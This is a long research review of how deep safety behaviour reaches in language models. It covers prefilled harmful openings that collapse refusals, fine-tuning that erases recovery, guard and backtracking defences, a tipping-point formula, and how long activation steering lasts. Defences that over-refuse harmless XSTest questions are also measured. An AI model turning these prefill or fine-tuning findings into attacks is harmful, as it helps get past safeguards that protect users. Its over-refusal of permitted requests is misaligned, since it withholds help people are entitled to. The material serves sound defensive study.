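In *Any-Depth Alignment*, Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) tested how far into a harmful answer a model can still recover. This required harmful answers much longer than safe models will write, so they fine-tuned a GPT model to comply with harmful requests and collected its answers to prompts from four datasets: AdvBench, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens. They gave the tested model the beginning of an answer as a prefill, ranging from tens of tokens to 2,500, and let it continue. A program then searched the next 50 tokens for refusal phrases such as "I cannot".

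With no added defence, a 25-token prefill cut models' refusal rates on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10%, even for OpenAI's gpt-oss. The table shows results for Google's Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens. The last two rows are versions of Any-Depth Alignment, the team's own method.

| Refusal or alarm after 500 harmful tokens | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
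| Google's version | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| With recovery training | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header and a fresh reply | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
| Header and a probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |

Any-Depth Alignment reuses the header, the tokens that chat software places between a user's message and the model's reply to mark the start of the model's turn. At regular intervals, such as every 100 tokens, the software copies the unfinished answer and adds the header to the copy. In one version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens after the header, and the software stops the real answer if they contain a refusal. In the other version, a probe uses the model's activations at the header to classify the text so far as harmful or harmless. The probe is a logistic regression, which adds up the activations with learned weights. If the check does not flag the answer,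 the software discards the copy and the answer continues. The probe's detection rate stayed near 100% at every depth up to 2,500 tokens on all the open models tested.

The header works because of the same habit that makes safety training shallow. In training data, refusals come directly after the header, so the model learns to assess there whether to refuse. Its activations at the header depend on all the preceding text, so when the header follows 500 tokens of a harmful answer, the model assesses those tokens as well as the request. In effect, the header turns the middle of an answer into the start of a new reply. Probes on activations at the header reached more than 99.5% accuracy on held-out text and beat probes on the last token of the answer in every model family. In Llama-3.1-8B, harmful and harmless texts became easier to separate at the header as the answer got longer, but harder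 to separate at the last token. An inserted line break carried a much weaker signal, so interruption alone doesn't explain the effect.

The probe could have achieved its near-perfect score by learning to recognise one model's style. Its harmful training examples and the test prefills both came from a GPT model fine-tuned to comply, while its harmless examples came from elsewhere. Attacks that work through the prompt are a better check because the tested model writes the harmful text itself. On Gemma-2-9B, the probe missed 2% of such attacks, averaged over four kinds, so style cannot be the whole explanation.

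Checking at intervals also means that if an answer turns harmful just after a check, almost 100 tokens can reach the user before the next one, enough for a short set of instructions. More frequent checks shorten this gap, and a probe check takes only about 25 milliseconds however long the answer is. But the probe requires access to the model's activations, so outsiders can use only the fresh-reply version on most commercial models. On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, that version restored refusal rates to at least 90% at all depths.

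### Does recovery training only push the failure point deeper?

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues argue that recovery training only delays unwanted behaviour. They say it starts an arms race, because attackers can make refusals collapse again by supplying more tokens than the training covered.

By their own figures, the decline is slower. The recovery-trained Gemma model refused about 90% of the time after harmful openings of 100 tokens and between 47% and 61% of the time after 500, depending on the dataset. This kind of recovery training uses harmful openings of at most about 100 tokens. If it only moved the failure point to the end of that range, the refusal rate at 500 tokens would be close to zero, as it is for the model without recovery training. Instead, the training carried over to openings five times longer, though less reliably. Lyu and colleagues found that failures rose gradually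 on Llama-2 but jumped just past the training length on Llama-3.1-8B. Even after that jump, 71% of the Llama-3.1 model's continuations from 100-token openings were not harmful. Recovery therefore becomes less reliable as the harmful opening gets longer, sometimes abruptly, but it does not disappear once the opening exceeds the training length.

How fast it weakens is uncertain because the team tested only two recovery-trained models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-2-7B. They report a typical refusal rate of about 40% at 500 tokens, which suggests that Llama did worse than Gemma. They also count Claude Sonnet 4 as deeply aligned and report that it refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens, but they don't show that Anthropic trained it on recovery examples. Testing a model with decoupled refusal training would be more informative, since that method uses openings as long as the entire harmful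 answer. If that model's refusal rate stayed level up to 2,500 tokens, the decline in the other two models would be due to their short training examples.

The scoring adds to the uncertainty. A search for refusal phrases misses a model that changes the subject, gives only general warnings or refuses after 60 tokens, and it counts "I cannot" as a refusal even if the model then complies. For the probe, any alarm counts as a refusal. The gap between 58.1% and 100% on AdvBench is therefore between how often one model writes certain phrases and how often a classifier raises an alarm.

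A more basic problem is that the model does not write the prefill itself. Suppose, as an invented example, that a recovery-trained model has a 3% chance of breaking off at each of the first 100 tokens of a harmful answer and no chance afterwards. If it is given 500 harmful tokens, it never refuses. But if it writes the whole answer itself, fewer than 5% of the harmful answers it starts will run past 100 tokens. The collapse at 500 tokens matters a great deal if an attacker can supply that many. But it is a poor measure of how often ordinary answers go wrong late, so it is not evidence of deferral.

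That argument supports recovery training only if the model breaks off early in its own harmful answers, and the evidence from prompt-based attacks is mixed. Averaged over four kinds of attack on AdvBench requests, recovery training reduced the success rate from 47.0% to 12.0% on Llama-2-7B, but only from 76.5% to 62.5% on Gemma-2-9B. One attack that rewrites the request succeeded slightly more often on the recovery-trained Gemma than on Google's version (94% against 92%). The same recovery-trained Gemma refused more than half the time after 500 prefilled tokens, so recovering from prefills does not guarantee that a model will interrupt a harmful answer it began itself.

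Later training can also undo the recovery. After 50 steps of further fine-tuning on harmless instructions, the Gemma model's refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10%. The header probe still detected more than 99% of harmful prefills after 1,000 such steps. For a company that adapts an open model to its own data, the loss of refusals after fine-tuning may matter more than the decline with depth.

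### Taking back what the model has written

A model that starts a harmful answer and then apologises has already produced harmful text. Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024), in *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, train a model to signal that such text should be discarded. To make training examples, they cut an unsafe answer at random points until a safety classifier labels the fragment unsafe. Given the request and this fragment, the model learns to write a special reset token followed by a safe answer. In a second stage, it learns from pairs of answers to prefer resetting over continuing an unsafe answer, and to prefer finishing a safe answer over resetting and writing an unsafe one. In use, software deletes everything up to and including the reset token.

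Llama-3-8B learned to reset mainly in the second stage of training. On harmful prompts, it reset in 0.2% of answers after the first stage and in 49.9% after the second. Its final answers were then unsafe 1.5% of the time, compared with 5.2% for a model trained on the same data without backtracking. When the experimenters supplied an opening that agreed to the request, 2.6% of answers were unsafe with backtracking and 85.0% without it. For the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the same test gave 11.6% with backtracking and 50.4% without it.

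Zhang, Chi and colleagues compare the method to a classifier that runs at every token. A longer harmful answer therefore gives the model more chances to reset, provided the probability of a reset at each token does not fall as the answer gets longer. The prefill test did not vary the length of the opening, so it cannot show whether that probability falls. Unfamiliar prompts weaken the method. One attack that produces long, elaborate prompts still succeeded 37% of the time on Llama and 60% on Gemma, which reset in only 23.5% of those answers.

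Backtracking is also a much weaker safeguard when a user can ask the same question repeatedly. When the researchers sampled one answer to each harmful prompt, the backtracking Llama gave unsafe answers 2.8% of the time. When they sampled ten, it gave at least one unsafe answer to 16% of prompts, which is still a large reduction from 66% without backtracking.

Most resets probably discarded text that would have stayed safe, since the backtracking model reset on half of the harmful prompts while the comparison model was unsafe on only about one in twenty. On these prompts, users waited about a second longer for the first usable token, and the system produced 12% fewer usable tokens per second. On ordinary requests, the models almost never reset, and their helpfulness scores stayed similar. A reset protects the reader only if the software has not yet displayed the text that it deletes.

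Restarting also discards the harmless part of a long answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) trains a model that outputs the type of violation and then the number of tokens to remove, so that it can repair the answer and keep the rest. Such training can damage a model if the examples are poor. A model trained using the data recipe of BSAFE, an earlier method of this kind, won 28.2% of comparisons on a general benchmark, against 71.8% for an ordinary instruction-tuned model.

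*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a separate guard model to detect unsafe answers and holds text back until the guard has checked it. The system keeps the latest 40 tokens in a hidden buffer and runs the guard each time the model has added 20. If the guard finds the answer unsafe, the system deletes the buffer and returns the model to its state 40 tokens earlier. The model then writes a short criticism of its own answer, which fills the buffer and steers what follows. The system allows up to five such attempts.

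The self-criticism matters more than the rollback. On a set of safety-related questions, 10.06% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers were harmful when it only deleted the buffer and sampled again. With the self-criticism, 4.53% were harmful, while the win rate against GPT-4o in a test of answer quality fell from 58.3% to 56.0%. A model that samples again from the same context will often continue in the same way, as one would expect from its tendency to continue a text as it began.

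Hu, Huang and colleagues then compared two ways of using more time to improve safety, allowing more attempts and enlarging the buffer. With a 20-token buffer, more attempts stopped helping once the harmful share fell to about 4.5%. Larger buffers kept reducing it, to about 1% when users waited an average of 120 tokens. More attempts probably stopped helping because some answers go wrong before the buffer begins. The software has already shown that text to the user and cannot remove it, so every new attempt continues from it. *CARE* therefore has no fixed depth at which it stops working, but it can fail whenever the guard detects a problem more than one buffer length after it starts.

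### Results on models from 2026

Yang, Zhao and Li (2026), in *J-Anchor*, repeated the 500-token test on newer models, including Google's Gemma 4 E4B and Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. They used a classifier to judge whether each continuation (up to 512 tokens) was harmful, which avoids the problems of searching for refusal phrases. Without a defence, 83% to 94% of continuations were harmful, depending on the model and dataset. Newer small models are therefore about as vulnerable to long prefills as older ones. None of the models had undergone recovery training, so the experiment does not show whether the effect of that training lasts any longer on newer models.

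The team also tested Any-Depth Alignment independently. The table shows harmful continuations on StrongREJECT after 500 supplied tokens, and refusals of the harmless XSTest questions with no tokens supplied.

| | Gemma 4: harmful | Gemma 4: harmless refused | Qwen3.5: harmful | Qwen3.5: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.3% | 12.0% | 91.7% | 6.0% |
| Header and a fresh reply | 0.3% | 37.6% | 0.0% | 48.0% |
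| Header and a probe | 8.9% | 60.4% | 1.3% | 40.8% |
| J-Anchor | 0.0% | 16.0% | 0.0% | 6.4% |

In the new tests, both header methods still stop most harmful continuations, but they block far more harmless answers than Zhang, Estornell and colleagues reported. On Gemma-2-9B, the original team found that the probe raised false alarms on 0.4% of XSTest questions and the fresh reply on 6.2%. Those figures leave out the model's own refusals, which came to 14.0% without any check. This difference in counting cannot explain the new result, because Gemma 4 refuses 12.0% of the questions by itself and the total with the probe is 60.4%, so the probe must have blocked answers to about 48% of the questions. The new team's version of the probe was not faulty in general either, since it raised the refusal rate on Llama-3.1-8B only from 7.6% to 8.4%. The header signal seems to separate harmful from merely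 alarming text much better in some models than in others.

Recovery training has a less consistent drawback. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues report that it often makes models, particularly Llama-2, refuse harmless questions at double-digit rates. However, the recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B refused 12.8% of XSTest questions, slightly fewer than Google's version.

J-Anchor is a form of activation steering. Yang, Zhao and Li translated the models' activations into vocabulary words and followed two signals through the prefill, one for refusal words and one for words such as "illegal" or "dangerous". The refusal signal fell to the level seen with harmless requests, while the harm signal weakened but stayed above that level. The activations still carried information about the harm after the models had stopped acting on it, which fits the finding that a header can bring the refusal back. J-Anchor records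 both signals at the header before the answer starts. Whenever the refusal signal later drops too low, J-Anchor adds the missing amount to the activations.

On Gemma 4, pushing the activations in random directions also cut harmful continuations to 0.3%, so the good result there does not depend on finding the right direction. The direction does matter on Qwen3.5, where random directions left 59.1% of continuations harmful. When J-Anchor corrected Qwen3.5's activations only while the model read the prefill, 18.2% of continuations were harmful, so restoring the refusal signal once was not enough to keep the model safe for the rest of the answer. The rate was 4.8% when J-Anchor corrected them only while the model wrote, and 0.0% when it did both.

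## A mathematical model of an answer that turns bad partway

An answer could turn bad without any interference if its own good text gradually made bad text more likely. Johnson and Huo (2025), in *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior*, derive a formula for when this would happen. They start from a single attention head and work out what text it would generate by itself. In their model, some changes delay the bad text and others prevent it.

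### How good text can lead to bad text

The model replaces the vocabulary with a few kinds of content, each represented by a vector. B is good content, such as "the Earth is round", D is bad content, such as "the Earth is flat", and P₁, P₂ and so on are the parts of the prompt. The dot product of two vectors, written B·D, is the sum of the products of their matching components. It is larger when the vectors point in similar directions and when they are longer. The head then writes as follows:

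1. It takes the dot product of the latest token with every token so far, and gives each one a weight that grows exponentially with the result. The weights sum to 1.
2. It uses these weights to average all the vectors into a context vector, c.
3. It writes B if c·B is larger than c·D, and D otherwise.
4. It adds the new token to the text and starts again.

If the prompt favours B, the answer opens with good content, and each new B pulls the context vector closer to B. This ought to keep the answer good. But if B·D is larger than B·B, every good token adds more to D's score than to B's, and D eventually wins. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give the number of good tokens before the first bad one as

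n* = Σᵢ (Pᵢ·B − Pᵢ·D) exp(Pᵢ·B/T) / [(B·D − B·B) exp(B·B/T)],

rounded up to a whole number. T is a scaling constant, equal to 8 in GPT-2. The numerator measures how strongly the prompt favours good content, and the denominator how far each good token moves the answer towards bad content. When both are positive, the answer tips after n* good tokens. If the prompt favours D, the answer is bad from the start. If the prompt favours B and the denominator is zero or negative, the answer never tips.

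The formula assumes a single head with no other layers, no information about word order and no learned matrices to transform the vectors. It also assumes greedy decoding, which always chooses the highest-scoring token.

Johnson and Huo (2025) work through an example in *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations* with a one-token prompt (0.383, −0.321), B = (0.820, 0), D = (0.866, 0.500) and T = 1. The prompt favours B by 0.143, and each B favours D by 0.038. The formula gives 2.6 when the exponentials are included, so the head outputs three good tokens before turning bad.

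In this example D has length 1.00 and B only 0.82. A delayed turn requires such a difference, because B·D can exceed B·B only if D is the longer vector. Real models use layer normalisation, which keeps vectors at similar lengths, though Johnson and Huo found that lengths still varied by 2–6%. If D is 4% longer than B, the cosine of the angle between them must exceed 0.96 for the answer to turn bad, so the vectors for good and bad content must point in almost the same direction.

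### Delay and prevention in a simpler version

The difference between delay and prevention is easier to see if we simplify the published formula by assuming that the head gives every token equal weight. This removes the exponentials, which changed n* by less than 1% in the cases Johnson and Huo studied in *Competition for attention*, but it raises the estimate in the small example above from 2.6 to 3.8.

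Let P be the sum of the prompt's m vectors. After n good tokens, the context vector is (P + nB)/(m + n). D wins once c·(D − B) exceeds 0, and dividing by m + n doesn't affect the sign, so the condition is

(P + nB)·(D − B) > 0.

Solving for the point at which the two sides are equal gives

n* = P·(B − D) / B·(D − B).

Suppose the numerator is 6 and the denominator 0.5. The scores are then equal after 12 good tokens, and the answer turns bad there if ties go to D. A safety text in the prompt that adds 4 to the numerator delays this to 20 tokens. A longer text would delay it further, but no finite amount of text would remove the tipping point. Halving the denominator instead also only delays it, to 24 tokens. Changing how good content relates to bad content can prevent the failure at any length if it makes B·(D − B) zero or negative, because good tokens then no longer reduce the prompt's advantage.

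A delay is enough if the answer ends before the tipping point, so Johnson and Huo suggest adding content that pushes the tipping point past the model's maximum output. The content must be relevant to the choice between B and D. "Please" and "thank you" have almost no effect in the formula because their vectors have dot products near zero with both B and D.

The group's examples show how much relevant content can matter. In *Competition for attention*, the output tips to bad after one good token when the prompt contains two tokens that lean towards D. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same vectors with those two tokens reversed to represent a lawyer drafting a brief. The head then produces two neutral tokens and six good ones before the output turns to invented case law.

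Safety text that appears once only delays tipping, but repeating it can prevent tipping. In the example with 6 and 0.5, eight good tokens use up 4 units of the prompt's advantage, so repeating the safety text after every eighth token would prevent tipping. Activation steering can also either prevent the turn or delay it, depending on its strength. As the answer gets longer, c approaches B, so D's lead approaches 0.5 but never reaches it. Steering that lowers D's lead by 0.5 at each step therefore prevents the turn. With four prompt vectors, steering that lowers it by 0.25 only delays the turn from 12 tokens to 28. These results follow from the simplified equation, and Johnson and Huo did not test them.

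### Tests on small models

The group tested the formula on six models with 124 to 410 million parameters: GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium from OpenAI, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M from the research group EleutherAI, and OPT-125M and OPT-350M from Meta. It gave each model three prompts, "Is the Earth flat?", "Are vaccines dangerous?" and "Is it fun to hurt people?", for 18 combinations of model and prompt.

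In *Fusion-fission forecasts when AI will shift to undesirable behavior*, Johnson and Huo (2026) wrote six good phrases and six bad ones for each question, ran them through the model and averaged each set's activations at the second-to-last layer to get the vectors B (good) and D (bad). They took the remaining vector from the prompt and the first generated token. The model then wrote up to 300 tokens with greedy decoding, and the observed n* was the point where its activations first favoured D over B.

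*Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts* (Johnson and Huo, 2026) scores the formula on whether it predicts an immediate turn (n* = 0) or a delayed one. The formula was right in 16 of the 18 cases. Leaving out two cases that were too close to call gives 15 of 16, the 94% reported in the paper. With the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B added, the total was 19 of 21.

These scores are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. Always predicting an immediate turn would have been right in 13 of the 18 cases, and the formula was right in only three more. The predicted and observed immediate turns also both depend on whether the activations favour D over B, so some of their agreement is automatic. A separate check based on the meaning of the generated sentences avoids this problem. It agreed with the activations in 16 of 18 cases, and both disagreements were false alarms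 caused by negation.

Sorting answers into immediate and delayed turns also leaves the formula's main claim, the number of good tokens before the turn, almost untested. The first version of *Competition for attention*, dated 17 February 2026, predicted that GPT-2 would tip after four good tokens on the vaccine question, and GPT-2 did write some safe content first. But Johnson and Huo had calculated n* after rescaling all vectors to equal length, so the denominator could not be positive. n* came out positive only because the numerator was negative too, and by their own derivation a negative numerator means that the answer is bad from the start. The prediction of four therefore does not follow from the model. *Fusion-fission forecasts* uses the original vector lengths.

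### One head in place of many layers

Huo and Johnson (2026), in *Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs*, extend the derivation to any number of attention layers and refer to the "massive over-simplifications" of the one-head version. Each layer mixes some of the prompt back into every later position, so extra layers delay the turn. The delay stops growing after about five layers when attention concentrates on a few tokens, but grows without limit as layers are added when attention is uniform. Real models may also have a tipping point, but n* cannot be read as a token count for them.

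Johnson and Huo defend reducing the model to a bare attention head by simulating one full transformer block, with ten heads and the other usual components. The bare head tipped at step 4, and the full block tipped at step 5.1 on average over 50 random starts. However, they used vectors that already made the bare head tip, and attention weights that were small random variations on its idealised ones. The result shows that the mechanism still works with noise, but training may change the weights much more.

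The only outside test found no single attention head that controlled the model's answers. Bhattacharjee and Lee (2025), in *Testing the spin-bath view of self-attention*, calculated how far each of GPT-2's 144 heads should favour the right answer over a wrong one on 20 factual prompts, and compared this with the full model's preference. The most predictive head had a correlation of about −0.70, so it tended to push against the answer the model favoured. If the heads were independent, at least one of the 144 would show a correlation that strong by chance about one time in ten. On one prompt, switching this head off barely changed the result, while switching off a head with little predictive value changed it considerably. Bhattacharjee and Lee nevertheless regard the study as strong support for the physics analogy. The study did not test whether answers turn bad partway.

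### Greedy decoding and averaged sentences

With greedy decoding, the hazard jumps from zero to one at n* instead of rising gradually. Johnson and Huo expect random sampling only to blur this transition, but the blur can be large. In the example with 6 and 0.5, suppose there are four prompt vectors and the head chooses D with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2g)), where g is D's lead, c·(D − B). The chance of a bad token is 5% at the first step and reaches 50% after 12 good tokens. By the fifth token, 59% of answers contain a bad token, although greedy decoding would keep all of them good until the twelfth. For a chatbot that samples its answers, n* is therefore a poor guide to how long most answers stay safe.

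Averaging each phrase into a single vector gives "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is not flat" similar vectors, because they share most of their words. This explains the two false alarms. It matters for safety because a refusal or correction often repeats the harmful idea with a "not". The choice of phrases also matters. When Johnson and Huo resampled their six phrases, the uncertainty range for the prompt's preference included zero for most combinations of model and prompt. *Fusion-fission forecasts* also describes n* as a number of sentences or phrases but measures it in tokens.

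### Models with safety interventions

Neither the group's papers nor Bhattacharjee and Lee's study calculates n* for a model with safety fine-tuning, activation steering or unlearning. The models in the 21-case test are plain text predictors with no safety training. For ChatGPT-4o, whose activations are not public, Johnson and Huo matched general features of its reported failures to parts of the formula. They also used Pythia-12B as a stand-in to calculate the prompt's preference for eight of the risky questions put to ChatGPT.

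Johnson and Huo's largest test used 207,443 chatbot replies from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. The odds of a bad reply rose with the share of earlier content that was bad (an odds ratio of 4.7), but hardly changed with the length of the conversation (1.04). They argue that only an account like theirs fits this pattern. But some users or topics may draw more bad replies throughout, so earlier bad content could predict later bad replies without causing them. The test also used labels for each message, not activations, so it did not check the formula itself.

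The closest they came to steering was comparing the direction from B to D in Pythia-12B with a refusal direction calculated by a standard method. The two overlapped on the three contentious questions, with cosines of 0.38 to 0.65. Pythia never learned to refuse, so the "refusal" direction probably reflects harmful subject matter. Taken at face value, the positive cosines mean that adding the "refusal" direction would favour bad content.

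Researchers could test this directly by calculating B·(D − B) in the same open model before and after safety fine-tuning, then having both versions write long answers. If training changed only the prompt's initial preference for good content, the formula predicts that answers would turn bad later. Autoregressive consistency would instead mean that an answer that starts well usually stays good.

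## How long activation steering lasts, within an answer and across turns

According to the simplified tipping equation, steering at a constant strength can either prevent an answer from turning bad or only delay this, depending on the strength. That prediction is untested, but several teams have measured how long steering keeps working in real models. Most steered towards or away from something harmless, such as a topic or a habit of double-checking, so their results are only indirect evidence about safety.

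In its basic form, activation steering replaces a token's activation h at a chosen layer with

h′ = h + αv,

where v is the steering direction and α sets the strength. Activations vary in length between layers and between models, so many researchers scale the push to the activation it changes: h′ = h + α‖h‖v̂, where ‖h‖ is the length of h and v̂ is v rescaled to length 1. If α = 0.3, the added vector is always 30% as long as the activation.

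The equation does not specify which tokens it applies to. Many methods steer at every token the model generates, and some also steer at the prompt's tokens. An operator can also steer at intervals, such as at each paragraph break, or only at the start of an answer. Steering only at the start can work only if the edit keeps influencing the model after the operator stops.

### How an edit reaches later tokens

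For each earlier token j, an attention head computes a key kⱼ and a value uⱼ from that token's activation. From the current token's activation it computes a query q. Its output is a weighted average of the values:

o(q) = Σⱼ aⱼuⱼ / Σⱼ aⱼ, where aⱼ = exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

and d is the number of components in a key. To avoid repeating work, the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache. After an edit, the model computes that token's later keys and values from the changed activation, and these stay in the cache. Steering can therefore affect token 500 even if it stopped at token 1. It can also do so through the text, because a push that makes the model write "Sorry" leaves that word in the context.

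Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, prove that editing the activation of one existing token can give an attention head exactly the same output as adding a token to the prompt. The edit changes both the token's key, which affects how much attention the token gets, and its value, which is what it contributes to the output. Such an edit exists if some change to the activation would alter the key in a way the query responds to without altering the value. The proof holds all other activations fixed and constructs the edit for one query. The query changes as the answer continues, and the two outputs may then differ. The difference is at most a constant times the distance from the new query to the nearest one for which the outputs match exactly. In OLMo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, they found that the difference increased with this distance. An early edit can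 therefore act like an instruction in the prompt, but the proof does not guarantee that it will keep doing so throughout the answer.

They also work out how strong a single push must be to replace many weak ones. If steering adds λv at a set S of tokens, a push at one token j comes closest to the same attention output with strength

β* = λ Σᵢ∈S aᵢ / aⱼ.

For example, if a head attends equally to 128 tokens steered at strength 0.1, matching their combined effect by steering one token takes a strength of 12.8. Among the strengths tested on OLMo, β* gave the smallest average difference. That does not make it the best strength for controlling behaviour, since repeated steering also changes which tokens the model generates.

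Steering a single token may have less effect as the text grows. If an attention head spread its attention evenly, the edited token would have 1% of the weight after 100 tokens and 0.1% after 1,000. Real heads often concentrate on a few tokens, so the loss can be much smaller. Steering every token avoids this dilution, but it fills the cache with edited keys and values, so any side effects of the steering direction can build up.

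### Answers that return to the question

Steering can also lose its effect while it is still being applied. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five chat models 38 everyday questions, such as how to darn a sock or calculate a probability. They steered the models towards irrelevant topics and counted the answers that returned to the question. The models were Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and the 2B, 9B and 27B versions of Gemma 2.

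The steering directions came from sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to a recognisable topic. For each question, the team picked a feature that the question did not normally activate and added its direction at every generated token. They adjusted the strength for each feature so that first attempts would score about 30 out of 100 on average, compared with roughly 90 without steering. Claude 4.5 Haiku gave the scores and divided each answer into separate attempts wherever the steered model openly started again, with words like "Wait, that's not right".

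In one example, the team steered Llama-3.3-70B towards human body positions, and the model began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation, which raised the score from 0 to 75. The steering still showed in an irrelevant mention of Snell's law, which is from optics.

When steered, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 answers. In 3.8% of all answers, its last attempt scored higher than its first, a recovery that McKenzie and colleagues call endogenous steering resistance. Each of the other four models recovered this way in fewer than 1% of answers. Without steering, none of 7,892 answers contained a restart. Steering Llama-3.3-70B with directions taken from Wikipedia articles instead of an autoencoder gave a similar recovery rate (3.6%).

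The comparison cannot show whether size explains the gap, because the models also differ in architecture and training. The team also steered Llama-3.3-70B at a layer where resistance was clearer, which may have raised its rate. However, the method counts only explicit restarts, so it misses answers that drift back to the question without comment. The team tried a second automatic judge for such cases but dropped it after a blind check. A human rater gave an average of 3.3 to answers that this judge scored at least 8 out of 10 for recovery.

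Restarts were most common at steering strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker steering left little to correct, and stronger steering made the text break down into repetition.

### What triggers a restart, and what follows it

A restart might be a reaction to the altered activations or only to the off-topic text. To find out, the team gave Llama-3.3-70B the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered answers as prefills and let it continue without steering. It restarted in 7.0% to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the prefill, and about 95% of the restarts improved the answer. With steering on throughout, the model restarted in 2% to 3% of answers to the same questions, and about half of those restarts improved the answer. This rate is below the 7.4% in the main experiment because the team needed long off-topic openings, which excluded questions where the model restarted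 early. Off-topic text is therefore enough to trigger a restart, so the model need not detect the interference. Steering makes restarts rarer and less successful.

Steering continues after a restart, yet the answer often stays on topic, possibly because recent on-topic text makes more on-topic text likely. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues scored only the continuation, using a separate measure of relevance. Steered answers with no special opening averaged 8.7. The average was 30.4 when the steered model continued an on-topic passage it had written without steering, and 54.5 when it continued from its own corrections. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest may arise because the wording of the correction provides a stronger context than ordinary on-topic text, or because correcting activates other internal processes.

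Selection could also explain part of the difference. The team counts an episode as a recovery only if the last attempt scores higher than the first. This favours episodes in which the text after the correction turned out well, and no such filter applies to the newly generated continuations.

The team then looked for features that contribute to restarts by comparing activations on questions paired with their own answers and with answers to something else. This yielded 26 features. Setting them to zero reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% of answers, so three quarters of the restarts remained. Successful restarts fell from 3.8% to 2.8%, whereas setting random features of similar activity to zero did not reduce them (4.2%). On 20 new questions, the rate also fell, from 5.0% to 3.8%, but with about 240 answers per condition, that is a difference of only three answers. About half of the 26 features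 were no more active on off-topic text than on relevant text, so the set does not cleanly detect digressions.

Telling Llama-3.3-70B in the prompt to stop and get back on track if it went off topic had a much larger effect. The model restarted in 31.7% of answers and improved in 14.8%. About half of the restarts still helped. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction also produced more restarts but not a higher success rate.

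### Would a suppressed harm come back?

McKenzie and colleagues did not steer along safety-relevant directions, which they list as an open problem. The claim that suppressed harmful behaviour would return is therefore an inference from how models treat irrelevant topics. In the equivalent safety failure, a model steered to refuse a harmful request would start again partway through the refusal and comply.

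This is probably rarer than a return from body positions to probability. The team excluded features with abstract meanings, such as one for rejecting a user's request diplomatically, because models struggle to treat steering along them as abnormal. Safety steering would use a similar feature. A refusal is also a fitting reply to a harmful request, and a model that has begun one usually continues it. Even if the 3.8% rate carried over, steering would fail in this way in about one answer in 26. Silent returns and users who tell the model to correct itself could add to that.

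### Steering at every paragraph break

A test of suppression over long answers suggests the opposite. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, steered Qwen3-1.7B, a small reasoning model, away from checking its own work. Such models often interrupt their reasoning with "Wait" or "Let me verify" and go over a step again. To find a steering direction against this habit, Vitenko used one model that describes an activation in words and another that turns a description back into an activation. When a description contained a prediction of doubt, Vitenko replaced it with a prediction that the solution would continue, then converted both versions of the description back into activations. The steering direction is the average difference between these activations. The software adds it only at paragraph breaks, about 3–5% of tokens, but with α = 1, so the added vector is as long as the activation.

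The table shows what share of paragraphs began with a doubt, across answers to 120 questions, mostly on school mathematics. As a control, Vitenko added a random vector of the same length in the same places.

| Position in the answer | No steering | Steered | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs 1–5 | 16.0% | 0.0% | 16.2% |
| 6–10 | 41.8% | 0.4% | 40.2% |
| 11–15 | 39.0% | 0.3% | 41.5% |
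| 16–20 | 40.7% | 0.0% | 42.9% |
| 21–30 | 41.6% | 0.5% | 43.0% |
| 31–50 | 46.8% | 0.0% | 43.1% |

The effect of steering did not fade up to the 50th paragraph. At the steered rates, a 50-paragraph answer would have about an 8% chance of containing at least one doubt, while an unsteered answer of that length would almost certainly contain one. Steering also shortens answers, so the figures for late paragraphs come only from answers that still ran long.

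A zero in the table does not prove that all checking had stopped, because these counts rely on English words such as "Wait". In one example, the steered model checked its result without using any such word. When Vitenko instead banned the words that usually open a doubt, the model went on checking in Chinese. On competition problems, full-strength steering made the model switch into Chinese in 37% of answers. Much of the checking probably had stopped, at least on easier questions, because a slightly different version of the method cut the total number of tokens by 45.8% on a full set of school mathematics problems. It cut only 14.1% on the competition problems.

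Vitenko also measured how much the edits left in the cache matter by running 789 finished answers through the model with and without the edits and comparing the probability of every token. For tokens directly after an edited paragraph break, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. The edits could affect all other tokens only through the cache, and for those tokens the median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1% of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2. Each edit works mainly by changing how the next paragraph begins, and the model then continues in line with that beginning. This resembles shallow safety training repeated at the start of every paragraph, which may be why the effect does not wear off.

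When steering began made little difference: it shortened answers by 48.6% when it started at the first paragraph break and by 44.2% when it started at token 1,024. Steering against harmful behaviour can't wait that long, because a thousand tokens of dangerous instructions may already be all a user needs. Users also don't ask the model to double-check itself, whereas a harmful request stays in the context and may keep prompting the behaviour that steering suppresses.

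### Steering only at the start

Zhu and Zhu steered OLMo 3 7B towards refusing requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. They started steering at the last token of the prompt and stopped after different numbers of tokens. For each duration, they chose the strength that gave the most control while preserving at least 80% of the model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Steering briefly achieved most of the control that steering at every token did, and steering for longer added a little more control but did more damage to general ability.

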